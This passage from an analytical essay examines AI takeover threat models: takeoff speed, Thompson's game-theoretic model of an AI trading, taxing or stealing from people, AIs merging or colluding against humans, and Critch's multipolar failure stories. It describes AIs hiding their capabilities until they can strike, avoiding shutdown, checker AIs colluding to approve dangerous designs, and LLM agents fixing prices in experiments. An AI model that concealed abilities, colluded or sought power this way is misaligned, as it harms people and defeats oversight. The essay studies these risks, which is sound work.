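A hidden system would also need physical equipment. Hanson pointed out that this is hard to assemble unnoticed when production is spread over many firms. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to predict how proteins fold could order custom proteins by post and use them to build tiny factories. Since then, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has become good enough at predicting protein structures to start replacing other methods. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky himself says that it has had little effect on the wider world. He had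 imagined a much more general system using this ability, so AlphaFold 2 doesn't refute him, but predicting protein structures evidently isn't enough by itself.

### Two durations

Bostrom's version of the argument compares how long takeoff lasts with how far apart the leading projects are, and it needs no equation for self-improvement. If the gap is six months, a three-week takeoff ends more than five months before the second project begins its own. If takeoff lasts ten years, the second project begins when the leader is a twentieth of the way through. If others follow every six months, about twenty will be in takeoff before the leader finishes.

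Judging by past technology races, the leading project would probably be months to a few years ahead of the next. The United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. With such gaps, a takeoff of days or weeks would probably leave one project with no rival, while a takeoff of decades would not. A takeoff of months or a few years could go either way. Bostrom thinks a project that reaches superintelligence months before the others might have enough time to stop them all.

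Projects in takeoff at the same time can still differ widely in capability. If each follows the same path six months behind the one before, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up when capability doubles every year, 64 times when it doubles every month, and 67 million times when it doubles every week. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single power could also emerge without a fast takeoff, based on historical analogies that Kokotajlo soon planned to rework.

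In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the length of takeoff made no difference. But the model assumes that systems can neither attack nor defend until takeoff is complete. In a long takeoff, a project that is most of the way through can already defend itself, which is why Bostrom's comparison matters.

The gap between the leader and its rivals may also change during takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes, describes Bostrom's model, in which an AI that has reached human level later passes a "crossover", after which it supplies most of the inputs to its own improvement. Until then, most of its progress comes from outside, and rivals may be able to use the same advances. The leader has its best chance of pulling away after the crossover, so a rival that starts six months behind could end up much further behind.

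### Why output figures might give no warning

Other powers can respond to a takeoff only if they notice it. Christiano expects them to notice, because AI that is slightly worse than superintelligence should already be transforming the economy. Yudkowsky replies that a system can have almost no effect even when it has nearly all the technology of its successor. He points out that no earlier cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions, and that chimps, though closely related to humans, did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

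He adds that world output tends to stay on its trend because many slow processes hold it there. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy takes up most of the remaining time before people get it. An AI that designed one in an hour would barely change that date. An AI that could ignore the bureaucracy could get the vaccine to people much sooner, but its effects wouldn't show up in the statistics until it acted.

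An AI might also hide its abilities. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hostile AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to do nothing suspicious for a year. Growth might even be lower than expected during that year, because the AI would be holding back.

Christiano answers that before an AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky accepts this but asks how long before. He notes that the Chicago reactor was almost critical an hour before it was critical, and that there is a huge difference between a neutron multiplication factor (*k*) of 0.999 and one of 1.001. Astral Codex Ten doubts that the comparison fits. An AI that does part of the research already speeds it up, so progress should accelerate gradually as AIs do more. Progress would leap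 only if better AI hardly helped research for a long stretch, and Yudkowsky offers little evidence of that.

I think Christiano has the better of this exchange on research, but the point about output largely survives.

A developer can use a system in its own laboratory long before regulators let it drive cars or prescribe drugs, so measures of AI research would show a takeoff sooner than measures of world output. Ordinary growth is poor evidence for either side, since both expect it until shortly before the end. A four-year doubling of world output would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, but by then takeoff would be well under way.

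### Why such a system would not trade

A party to a bargain has power if it can withhold something the other side wants or do something the other side fears. People now have both kinds of power over AI systems, because they own the chips and power stations and can switch the systems off. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with its own molecular factories would no longer need people's supplies, and that people could no longer switch off an AI that had spread beyond its makers' control. On his account, both changes would happen before people knew there was anything to negotiate.

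In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI with no concern for people and a decisive lead, which gets 10 units of value if it shares its technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over the universe. If a failed takeover leaves it with nothing, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 1 percent. The figures are only illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If trade were worth 600, the AI would need a 60 percent chance. Most of the universe also belongs to nobody, so an AI could take nearly all of it without robbing anyone. Yudkowsky thinks it would want people's share as well, but that depends on how much it would lose by sparing them.

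Hanson agreed that an AI that sees itself in a total war will fight rather than trade. But he said that people can see any big technology as a total war, and that if enough of them do, they will start one. He wanted AI firms to seek profits and let themselves become dependent on one another, expecting others to do the same. Yudkowsky replied that expectations matter only sometimes. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can win everything, even if nobody shares. If it is somewhat steeper, sharing prevents one party from dominating, so it matters what each expects of the others. But if progress comes in sudden, large jumps, whoever makes the next discovery can take over, no matter how much everyone had shared. He thought AI fit this last case, and Hanson said he had yet to see a good argument for that.

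People might try to make a deal earlier, while the AI still needs them. Yudkowsky accepts that a treaty could hold if something made it binding, such as inspection of the AI's source code. Without that, good behaviour would prove little, because an AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have reason to cooperate until it was certain of hiding everything, and then to strike.

Yudkowsky prefers a single power with the right goals to a future of many armed powers, which he finds abhorrent because they would waste so much on defence and deterrence. He therefore puts his hopes in the design of the first such system rather than in bargaining with it.

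### Why past leaders held back

A power that could dominate the world might still choose not to. The United States did not try to conquer everyone else while it alone had atomic bombs. Such an attempt might well have failed, but Bostrom also gives reasons why human leaders tend to hold back even when their chances are good. He doubts that those reasons would restrain an AI.

One is aversion to risk. Few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss to double it, because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their wealth would please them. An AI that values each paperclip as much as the last has no such reason for caution. It would be indifferent to a fair coin toss and would accept the bet if its chance of winning were 51 percent. But an AI might instead have a goal it could mostly achieve with modest resources, and it would then have much less to gain from a gamble.

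Human leaders also depend on other people. Bostrom imagines a group of 100 in which 60 conspire to seize power from the rest, after which 35 of the 60 could do the same to the other 25. Anyone invited to join therefore has reason to hesitate, much as in Hanson's argument about short people killing the tall. A single AI has no fellow conspirators to fear, and many copies of it need not fear one another if they all share one goal. Yudkowsky thinks people who expect any sufficiently large mind to split into quarrelling parts are generalising from humans, whom evolution made selfish. He notes that the cells of a brain do not compete with one another in this way.

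Finally, many people refuse to do certain things however much they would gain. An AI would have such scruples only if it acquired them in training. Developers now train their systems to refuse harmful requests, so an AI may have some of this restraint. But the restraint would have to survive every change the AI made to itself on the way to superintelligence, including changes no person had checked.

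## A model in which AI powers choose between trading, taxing and stealing

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, models a zinc-seeking AI with no scruples and works out when it would still hold back. He weakens people's position step by step. At first they can punish theft. Then the AI becomes too strong to punish, but people can move to a rival AI. Next they have nowhere to go, and finally the AI has no stake in their future. The framework covers both Hanson's world of enforceable law and Yudkowsky's single dominant system, so it can show how much the number of powers matters.

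### People can punish theft

The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can let the theft go or punish the AI at their own expense, for example by fining it, capping its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI does best if it steals and gets away with it, but it would rather pay the market price than steal and be punished.

The outcome therefore depends on whether people would actually punish theft. Suppose punishing costs them 5. If the theft costs them 8, they will punish it, and the AI, expecting this, buys the zinc. If the theft costs them only 3, punishing it would cost more than the theft itself, so the AI steals. Thompson concludes that people would tolerate some theft by AIs, much as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing would be too expensive.

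An AI that understood this could keep each theft just too small to be worth punishing and still take a great deal over time. In practice, people who expect more thefts have a reason to punish even at a loss, to deter the next one. Thompson's game is played only once, so it leaves out this reason to punish.

The model also gives people no chance to strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) studies a game in which people can trust an AI or try to disable it in advance, and the AI can cooperate or fight. Peace is stable only if the AI would lose by starting a fight. Even then, a second equilibrium exists in which both sides attack because each expects the other to.

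### People can leave

Now suppose that the AI can evade or undo any punishment, but that equally strong AIs control nearby areas. People can respond to a theft by permanently moving some of their zinc production to a rival's area. The game repeats indefinitely. The AI also has a milder option, which Thompson calls skimming, where it takes part of the zinc but leaves people enough that they stay.

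Let *S* be what the AI gets in one period by stealing everything and *T* what it gets by taking part. Let *s* be what it gets in each period after a theft, once people have moved production away. With a discount factor of *δ*, skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*). Stealing brings *S* once and *s* in every later period, so the AI prefers to skim if

*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

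*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right side is what the AI gains immediately by taking everything instead of part. The left side is the fall in its takings after a theft, discounted by one period. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI skims instead of stealing when *δ* is at least 0.5. At *δ* = 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing 28. At *δ* = 0.4, skimming is worth 10 and stealing about 11.3, so the AI steals.

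Buying the zinc is the AI's worst option, so it doesn't enter the comparison. Thompson assumes that paying the market price would leave the AI with less than robbing whoever remained after the others had fled. An AI too strong to punish therefore never trades in this case. When it doesn't steal, people pay it tribute and get nothing in return.

The threat to leave works only if life under the rival is better. Thompson assumes that the rival takes less, and suggests that it might need less zinc, be more benevolent or have a comparative advantage in stealing. This assumption is weakest when the AIs are alike. If the local AI is too impatient to skim, a rival with the same design probably is too, so people who fled to it would gain little. The AIs might also collude, in which case Thompson assumes that people cannot escape.

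People must also be able to take their production with them. A mining engineer can move to another AI's territory but can't take a zinc deposit along. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) points out that a boycott can protect the weak when they can move and the strong can't, but fails when the reverse is true.

### One AI and nowhere to go

Thompson uses an argument about dictators for the case of a single dominant AI. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yuxiang, taxed people heavily but also suppressed bandits, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. The economist Mancur Olson wanted to know why people would prefer a thief who stayed permanently.

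Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argues that a roving bandit takes everything because he gains nothing from what his victims produce next year. People who expect to be robbed this way produce very little. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and keeps other thieves out, can take a share of next year's output, so he leaves people enough to make producing worthwhile. Olson calls this stake an encompassing interest. A ruler who takes a third of national income will also spend money on public services until the last dollar spent raises national income by three dollars, because he collects one of those three.

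Thompson puts the AI in the ruler's place. It can tax people and collect *T* every period, or steal everything and get *S*. After a theft, its takings fall to *s* because people have lost the incentive or the means to produce. This is a different reason than in the case with rivals, but the calculation and the condition for restraint are the same.

The number of powers therefore matters only through its effect on *S*, *T* and *s*. These illustrative figures show that the effect can go either way:

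| Situation | *S* | *T* | *s* | Lowest *δ* at which the AI holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| People can't leave and must keep producing to live | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Most people flee after a theft | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Most people flee, and rivals offer much lower taxes | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |

Easy escape makes theft less attractive because it leaves the thief with less afterwards. But if rivals offer people better terms, the local AI has to take less to keep them, which makes stealing everything more tempting by comparison. This follows from Thompson's condition, though he doesn't draw the conclusion himself. Competition gives people a better deal if the AI is patient enough to offer one, but it also requires the AI to be more patient.

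An AI that taxed people instead of stealing everything could still leave them poor. Olson expects a self-interested ruler to choose the tax rate that raises the most revenue. Suppose people would produce 100 if untaxed, and 1 less for every percentage point of tax. The ruler would then set a rate of 50 percent. Output would fall to 50, the ruler would take 25, and people would keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had untaxed. Thompson reasons similarly that an AI that enslaved people would provide food, healthcare and education as long as these raised its long-run takings. By the same logic, it would have no reason to provide them to anyone too old or ill to produce.

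The economist Tyler Cowen was never fully convinced by Olson's theory. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objects that it treats rulers as something like profit-maximisers, which Stalin and Mao were not. This objection is serious for a theory of human dictators but less so for Thompson, because an AI that cares only about paperclips may fit the theory better than any dictator has.

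The assumption that the AI is patient is a bigger problem. Olson notes that a ruler who expects to last only a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's taxes on it. He suggests this is why subjects could sincerely say "long live the king". Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. But an AI that lasts for centuries could still lose its territory next month. Suppose it values the next period as much as this one, but has a 60 percent chance of losing power to a rival or a newer system before then. If it gets nothing after losing power, its effective discount factor is 0.4, and in the first example it steals.

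A close race between AIs might therefore make all of them impatient, while a single AI with no challengers could wait. This weakens the case for relying on rivalry to protect people. Rivalry lets people leave one AI for another, but it also gives each AI a reason to take what it can before it loses the chance.

Thompson suggests that a dominant AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rates or capping its share, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more. Olson doubts that an autocrat can make such promises fully credible, since no court can overrule him. In his view, secure property rights depend on a balance of power, as in England after 1689, when no group was strong enough to rule the others.

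Olson warns that even with a balance of power, the result may be several small autocracies if each leader controls a separate territory. Leaders have more reason to share power when their followers live mixed together, so that nobody can carve out a territory. Thompson's rival AIs, each with a monopoly on theft in its own area, are much like Olson's small autocracies. Hanson's AIs, which work alongside people and one another under the same law, are closer to England after 1689.

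### One chance to take

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take people's zinc. This could happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same supply and none could count on taxing it later. Thompson uses Leeson's work on African trade to argue that people could protect themselves even when theft looks inevitable.

Leeson studied west central Africa in the later nineteenth century, using the reports of about 20 European travellers. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, carried goods such as cloth, tobacco and gin inland and returned with ivory, beeswax and rubber. The caravans were often stronger than the villages they visited. They controlled the supply of guns, could pick weak targets, and could escape to the coast with whatever they stole.

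Villagers responded by keeping few goods on hand, which left traders little to steal. Traders instead had to pay in advance for goods that nobody had collected yet, such as rubber and ivory. A trader who wanted ivory paid an elephant hunter and then waited months or even years for the tusks.

In Thompson's version, the AI gets *S* if it steals a large surplus, *E* if it buys zinc, *I* if it leaves people alone, and *s* if it robs people who have only enough to live on. These payoffs rank *S* > *E* > *I* > *s*. If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only what they need. Robbing them is then worth less to the AI than leaving them alone. But it can also pay now for zinc that people will produce later. If *β* is its discount factor over the wait, it pays in advance when

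*βE* ≥ *I*

If *E* is 5 and *I* is 3, *β* must be at least 0.6. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise come back and take what little they have. If the AI is less patient, with *β* below 0.6, it ignores them and they live at subsistence level.

Thompson's payoffs seem to contradict his claim that people's welfare gets worse in each successive case. In the last case, an AI patient enough to buy on credit pays people the full price, which gives them their highest payoff, whereas the patient ruler in the previous case taxes them forever. The payoffs differ because the model lets people withhold production only in the last case. A ruler who could force people to work would take that power away.

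Leeson's evidence also shows that credit protected ivory and rubber better than slaves and livestock, which already existed and which a caravan could take. Travellers rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were more important to the trade, but mention it often in the second half. This fits Leeson's theory but isn't conclusive, because rubber and ivory take time to collect and traders might have had to pay in advance anyway. Much of what an AI would want from people, such as land, chips and power stations, already exists, so it is more like livestock than uncollected rubber.

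Villages that couldn't hide their wealth sometimes charged caravans for permission to trade. If plundering a village was worth 6 to a caravan and trading on credit was worth 9, the village could charge up to 3. Payments from patient traders helped cover the villagers' losses to impatient ones, who plundered villages regardless.

Villagers usually took their advances in goods that they soon used up, such as alcohol and tobacco, so a trader couldn't return and seize them. An AI's advance payment would also need to be hard to take back. Food and medicine would be fairly safe, unlike money in an account that the AI could empty.

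Debt had another benefit, but only when there were several strong parties. A trader who had paid in advance needed the villagers alive and well to collect, so he had a reason to stop other caravans from attacking them. If AIs lent to people in the same way, each would have some interest in protecting its debtors from other AIs.

### Three conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson concludes from these cases that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. If any one of these conditions fails by a wide enough margin, he argues, the AI will not take everything.

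Being able to leave protects people less than this suggests. In the model, an impatient AI steals even when people can go elsewhere, and leaving only saves them from later thefts. That helps if the first theft takes a year's zinc, but not if it kills them. People have to rely on punishment, the AI's patience, or having very little to steal to prevent a theft that nobody would survive.

Some researchers want to make AI safer by building "myopic" systems that care only about the near future, because such systems should have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire by turning a powerful AI into a roving bandit. With a discount factor of 0.3, the AI in the first example steals everything. But a myopic AI also has less reason to spend years becoming powerful, so the warning applies mainly to systems that acquire great power without having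 to plan for it, perhaps because people hand it to them.

Gans (2018) makes a different argument for restraint in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. Thompson's last three cases begin with an AI already too strong to punish, while Gans considers whether an AI would choose to become that strong. In his model, the strong can take everything from the weak, and a new AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that this AI can gain power only by building a separate AI that specialises in gathering it.

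The paperclip AI then faces the same problem as the people who built it. An AI able to seize resources would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it would take the maker's resources along with everyone else's, and no paperclips would get made. A paperclip AI that understands this never switches such an AI on. It can safely build AIs that do research, because they have no power to seize anything and would have the same reason not to create an AI that could. The paperclip AI therefore has to get its resources through voluntary trade.

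The stronger AI's maker might try to solve the problem by ordering it to hand over whatever it seized. Gans argues that the stronger AI could never be certain it had finished the job, so it would keep gathering power in case it needed more, and would avoid being switched off in case its maker still needed it.

Gans acknowledges that his result fails if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goal without creating a separate agent. It would presumably also fail if the AI could make copies that reliably shared its goal, or if it were better than people at controlling other AIs. Thompson deliberately takes the harder case of an AI strong enough to control any agents it creates. Gans's argument also doesn't cover an AI that wants power from the start. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, he says the greater risk is that a person will build an AI with the goal of acquiring power,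 and that it will succeed.

### If people respond slowly

Thompson assumes that people respond to a theft by the next period and that only people can produce the zinc. Both assumptions could fail during a takeoff. The two extensions below are not Thompson's, but they use his payoffs.

Suppose first that people need *n* periods to notice a theft, agree on what to do and move their production. The AI can then take *S* in each of the first *n* periods, and gets *s* in each period after that. It holds back only if

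*δⁿ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With the figures from the first example, the AI steals unless *δⁿ* is at least 0.5. At *δ* = 0.9, *δⁿ* is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so the AI steals if people need seven or more periods to respond.

Whether an AI passes this test depends on how heavily it discounts the whole time people need to respond, not on how quickly it acts. A faster AI fits more periods into that time but discounts each one less. If its only reason for impatience is a 10 percent chance each month of losing power, people have six months to respond. If the chance is 1 percent a month, they have more than five and a half years.

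On this account, fast takeoff is dangerous mainly because it makes every AI's position less secure, while courts, governments and mining companies act no faster than before. The extension is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that people keep producing at the full rate while the AI takes everything. If production fell sooner, theft would be less attractive.

### If the AI can replace people

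Thompson's AI wants people's future output because of comparative advantage: its computing power might be worth more in designing nanomachines than in producing zinc.

Now suppose that after a theft the AI can put machines in people's place and earn *R* in every later period, after paying for the machines. Replacing *s* with *R* in the original comparison gives a new condition for restraint:

*T* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*S* + *δR*

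The right side is a weighted average of *S* and *R*, and greater patience shifts the weight from *S*, the immediate theft, to *R*, the income from the machines. Stealing everything always brings in more at first than taking part, so *S* is greater than *T*. If *R* is also greater than *T*, so is the average, and the AI steals however patient it is. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *δ* is 0.9, the AI refrains from stealing only if *R* is below about 5.6. For an almost perfectly patient AI, that limit is close to 6.

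*R* is what an AI could earn from the things it would have to take from people, such as their land, ore and electricity. It excludes what machines could produce without taking anything from people, because an AI that built factories on empty land could keep the output and still tax people. People are in danger if machines could make more from those resources than people pay in tax.

Yudkowsky similarly points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that comparative advantage did not guarantee that Europeans would grow richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the people's labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. The formula also doesn't determine how cheaply an AI could replace human work.

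*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) also makes the comparison with what an AI could do alone. It models people and AI as bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only as payment for what they provide. The AI benefits from the relationship only if it does better than it would with all the resources and no human contribution. The same reasoning can apply to human rulers. Drago argues in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies that get most of their income from AI won't need people for revenue.

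*R* is also likely to rise over time. An AI might tax people for years because its machines aren't good enough yet, and spend the revenue on improving them. It would behave well in those years out of self-interest, and stop when the machines became the better source of income. People who foresaw this would have reason to act while the AI still needed them.

Replacement also weakens Thompson's other protections. A rival AI with its own machines has little reason to offer refugees better terms, and people gain nothing by withholding zinc that machines can produce. Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal but might do great damage as a side effect of its work. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, though they would still need to have something it wanted. Punishment is different because it depends on how much people can harm the AI, not on how useful they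 are to it.

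## The case that people lose even when many AI powers compete

A rival AI has reason to protect people only if they can give it something or hurt somebody. On the most pessimistic view of a world with many AI powers, people will eventually be able to do neither, and the number of powers will then hardly matter to them. The powers might make peace and leave people out of the deal, or they might keep competing until none of them can spare the resources to look after people.

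### Bargains that leave people out

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008), a computer engineer who writes about AI, compared AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because each side hides what it knows. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the managers of the new company may serve themselves instead of its owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third one to pursue the goals of both.

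Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units, and the first AI has a 60 percent chance of winning the other 80. If they fight, the first can expect 48 units and the second 32. Both would do better by splitting the 100 units 58 to 42. Now suppose that 10 of those units belong to people, who would lose any fight without doing any damage. The AIs would still divide all 100 units between themselves. If people could destroy 5 units before they lost, the AIs would be willing to leave them up to 5 to avoid that loss.

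States often fail to reach such settlements because either side could break its promise later. Two AIs might avoid this problem by building their joint successor at a site both can inspect and giving it their resources a little at a time. If one stopped early, the other would have lost little. Later, the successor would be strong enough to enforce the rest of the agreement. Once both original AIs had shut down, neither could break the agreement, and a single power would have replaced the two.

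Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity. He expects them to trust one another's promises by reasoning about one another's code, which people can't do reliably. Suppose people ask an AI that wants paperclips to check designs made by an AI that wants staples. The staple AI could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let a dangerous design through. If the paperclip AI could verify that commitment, it would approve the design.

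Dai later applied the idea to Hanson's hope that AIs will keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he argues that AIs that can merge would not need law among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions would probably be futile. Merging would also remove each AI's fear of being the next victim after people, since the parts of a merged AI have no separate property to lose.

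Hanson finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into a single system, according to *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*. He has also noted that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go further and expect bargains between AIs to fail. A weaker AI gets little protection by making concessions to a stronger one, because the stronger one can still gain by attacking later, and the concessions may even help it do so. Each side also has reason to lie about its strength.

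These objections are convincing for early systems. Current AIs can't merge, and their ability to make binding agreements will probably improve gradually. Law would be most useful to them while they can cooperate well enough to maintain courts but not well enough to do without them. The protection Hanson describes could therefore be real but temporary.

AIs may also find it easier to bargain with one another than with people. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that talks between people and AIs are especially likely to break down, partly because people can't easily measure an AI's abilities or interpret its reasoning. If AIs can judge these things in one another better than people can, they will be able to settle disputes among themselves that they couldn't settle with people.

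Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, answers with the example of Alaska. Its total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, and each of their residents would gain about $3,000. Like Hanson, Assadi thinks the fear of being next deters such seizures, and he adds that people who expected to lose their property would stop working and investing. In his interview with Filan, he proposes giving AIs property rights so that they become part of the existing system and rely on it. This is a sensible response to Dai, because AIs that already had savings and contracts under human law would have something to lose by abandoning it. But it would work only while the AIs remained separate owners. Alaskans are also protected by their votes, their senators and their relatives in other states.

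Several powers can restrain one another and still be free to mistreat outsiders. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises the concern that AIs might deal with one another through voluntary cooperation and checks and balances, yet act towards people like an unchecked government. The United States Constitution divided power among three branches, but slavery lasted under it for more than seventy years.

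### What colonial history supports

Writers who hold this view often compare humans to the peoples whom Europeans colonised. The colonisers' fierce rivalry did little to stop them. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent an expedition to Mexico to arrest Hernán Cortés. Cortés defeated it and recruited most of the survivors for his war against the Aztecs. Britain and France fought each other in North America and India for much of the eighteenth century while taking land in both. Spain and Portugal instead agreed in 1494 to divide the newly discovered lands between them along a line through the Atlantic.

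But some local peoples benefited from these rivalries, at least for a time. Cortés relied on thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, and under Spanish rule Tlaxcala kept its own government and some privileges. The Iroquois in North America traded furs with both the British and the French and could threaten to side with either. They lost much of that leverage in 1763, when France gave up its territory there. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it had to give up land. Ethiopia bought European rifles and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896.

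These peoples had furs, soldiers or a useful location to offer, or could use their rivals' weapons as well as the rivals did. Early in a takeoff, people would have much more to offer AI powers than the Iroquois had for France, because people own the chips and power stations and make the laws. Later, a human army might add nothing to one run by machines. The comparison is a good reason not to count on rivalry alone, and also a reason to make alliances early.

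### Paying AIs to inform on one another

AIs that don't share people's goals probably don't share one another's either. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes and then disputes a plan to exploit this by giving AIs reasons to betray one another and cooperate with people.

Large conspiracies are fragile. If each of ten AIs has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting a plot, the plot has a 60 percent chance of staying secret. With fifty AIs, that chance falls to 8 percent. People could make a report more likely by offering a reward. Suppose each of ten plotters expects a tenth of the world's resources if the plot succeeds and nothing if it fails. A reward of 2 percent of those resources would tempt any plotter that thought the chance of success was below 20 percent.

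The AIs would have to believe that people would keep their word, and 2 percent of the world's resources is a lot to promise. The chances of betrayal might not be independent either, because fifty copies of one model could all reach the same decision. The number of distinct designs therefore matters more than the number of systems.

Experiments with language models have already produced some collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had AI agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices but could not message each other, and nobody told them to collude. In a market with two firms and a production cost of 1, ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.92 and earn about 50% more. The agents quickly settled on prices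 above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how far above, and the agents seem to have kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which agents manage competing vending machines and can email one another. It tells the agents to do whatever it takes to end the year with as much money as possible. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix their prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

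In both experiments, sellers with separate interests stopped competing, at the expense of customers who had no part in the arrangement. Pessimists expect the same pattern on a much larger scale. But neither arrangement was binding, and any agent could have undercut the others in the next round. Human price-fixing cartels often collapse because each member gains by cheating. Stronger AI systems might be better at catching cheats, but these experiments didn't test whether they could make binding promises. Since the wording of the instructions mattered so much, developers may have more influence over collusion than the pessimists assume.

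### Failure with no single culprit

AI powers could endanger people even without colluding. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. In the first, companies start using AI tools that do the work of managers. The companies that automate make decisions and deals faster, and the rest have to follow or fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they can operate without anyone else.

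People are content for a long time because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Regulators can't easily prove harm while consumers are benefiting. By the time people realise that the companies aren't serving them, they depend on the factories for basic needs, and the factories are well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

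Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with strict rules lose business to those with looser ones and end up loosening their own. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops, the others carry on and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company would leave in place the competition that drives the process.

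In his fastest story, three automated organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory builds five more a day, so one could become about 60 million in ten days if materials didn't run out. To avoid a war, the three organisations divide the planet and the space above it into sectors, so people lose through both competition and collusion.

There is already some evidence that markets run by AI agents can reward the wrong things. Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which AI agents shopping for customers dealt with agents representing businesses. The customers' agents were strongly inclined to accept the first offer, which made a fast response worth 10 to 30 times as much as better quality. A business in such a market would have an incentive to speed up its replies and neglect its product.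 But this was a flaw in particular models, and customers would have good reason to pay for agents without it.

In the discussion of Critch's post, Christiano asked why the companies' owners would lose out. An AI that served its shareholders faithfully could compete and invest as hard as any other, and then give them the proceeds. Keeping people alive and comfortable would cost a rich economy very little, so firms that did it would hardly fall behind. Suppose most firms reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people. Christiano estimated that its share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the loss is smaller, at about a third:

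10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

Whether people lose depends on how much it costs to look after them. A firm that could reinvest only half its income would keep about 1 percent of its original share. Costs that high are most likely early in a takeoff, when the economy is still small compared with people's needs.

Critch replied that owners would give up control gradually. At first, an automated chief executive would check its decisions with the board. The checks would slow the company down, so the board would tell it to stop asking. Every board might prefer that all companies kept the checks, but none would want to be the only one keeping them. Christiano objected that an AI which keeps its owners happy while drifting away from what they want is simply misaligned, and that researchers should fix it.

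They are describing two parts of the same failure. Competition gives boards a reason to hand power to an AI they haven't checked properly, and harm follows if the AI is flawed. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, noted in the same discussion that the United States, its main allies and China together produce about two fifths of world output, and that these powers have regulated companies over much smaller dangers than extinction. He thought that if their AI advisers honestly told them what was coming, those governments would be few enough to reach an agreement and strong enough to enforce it. Critch's stories are therefore much less likely if governments have AI systems they can trust. He put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 percent.

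### When institutions no longer need people

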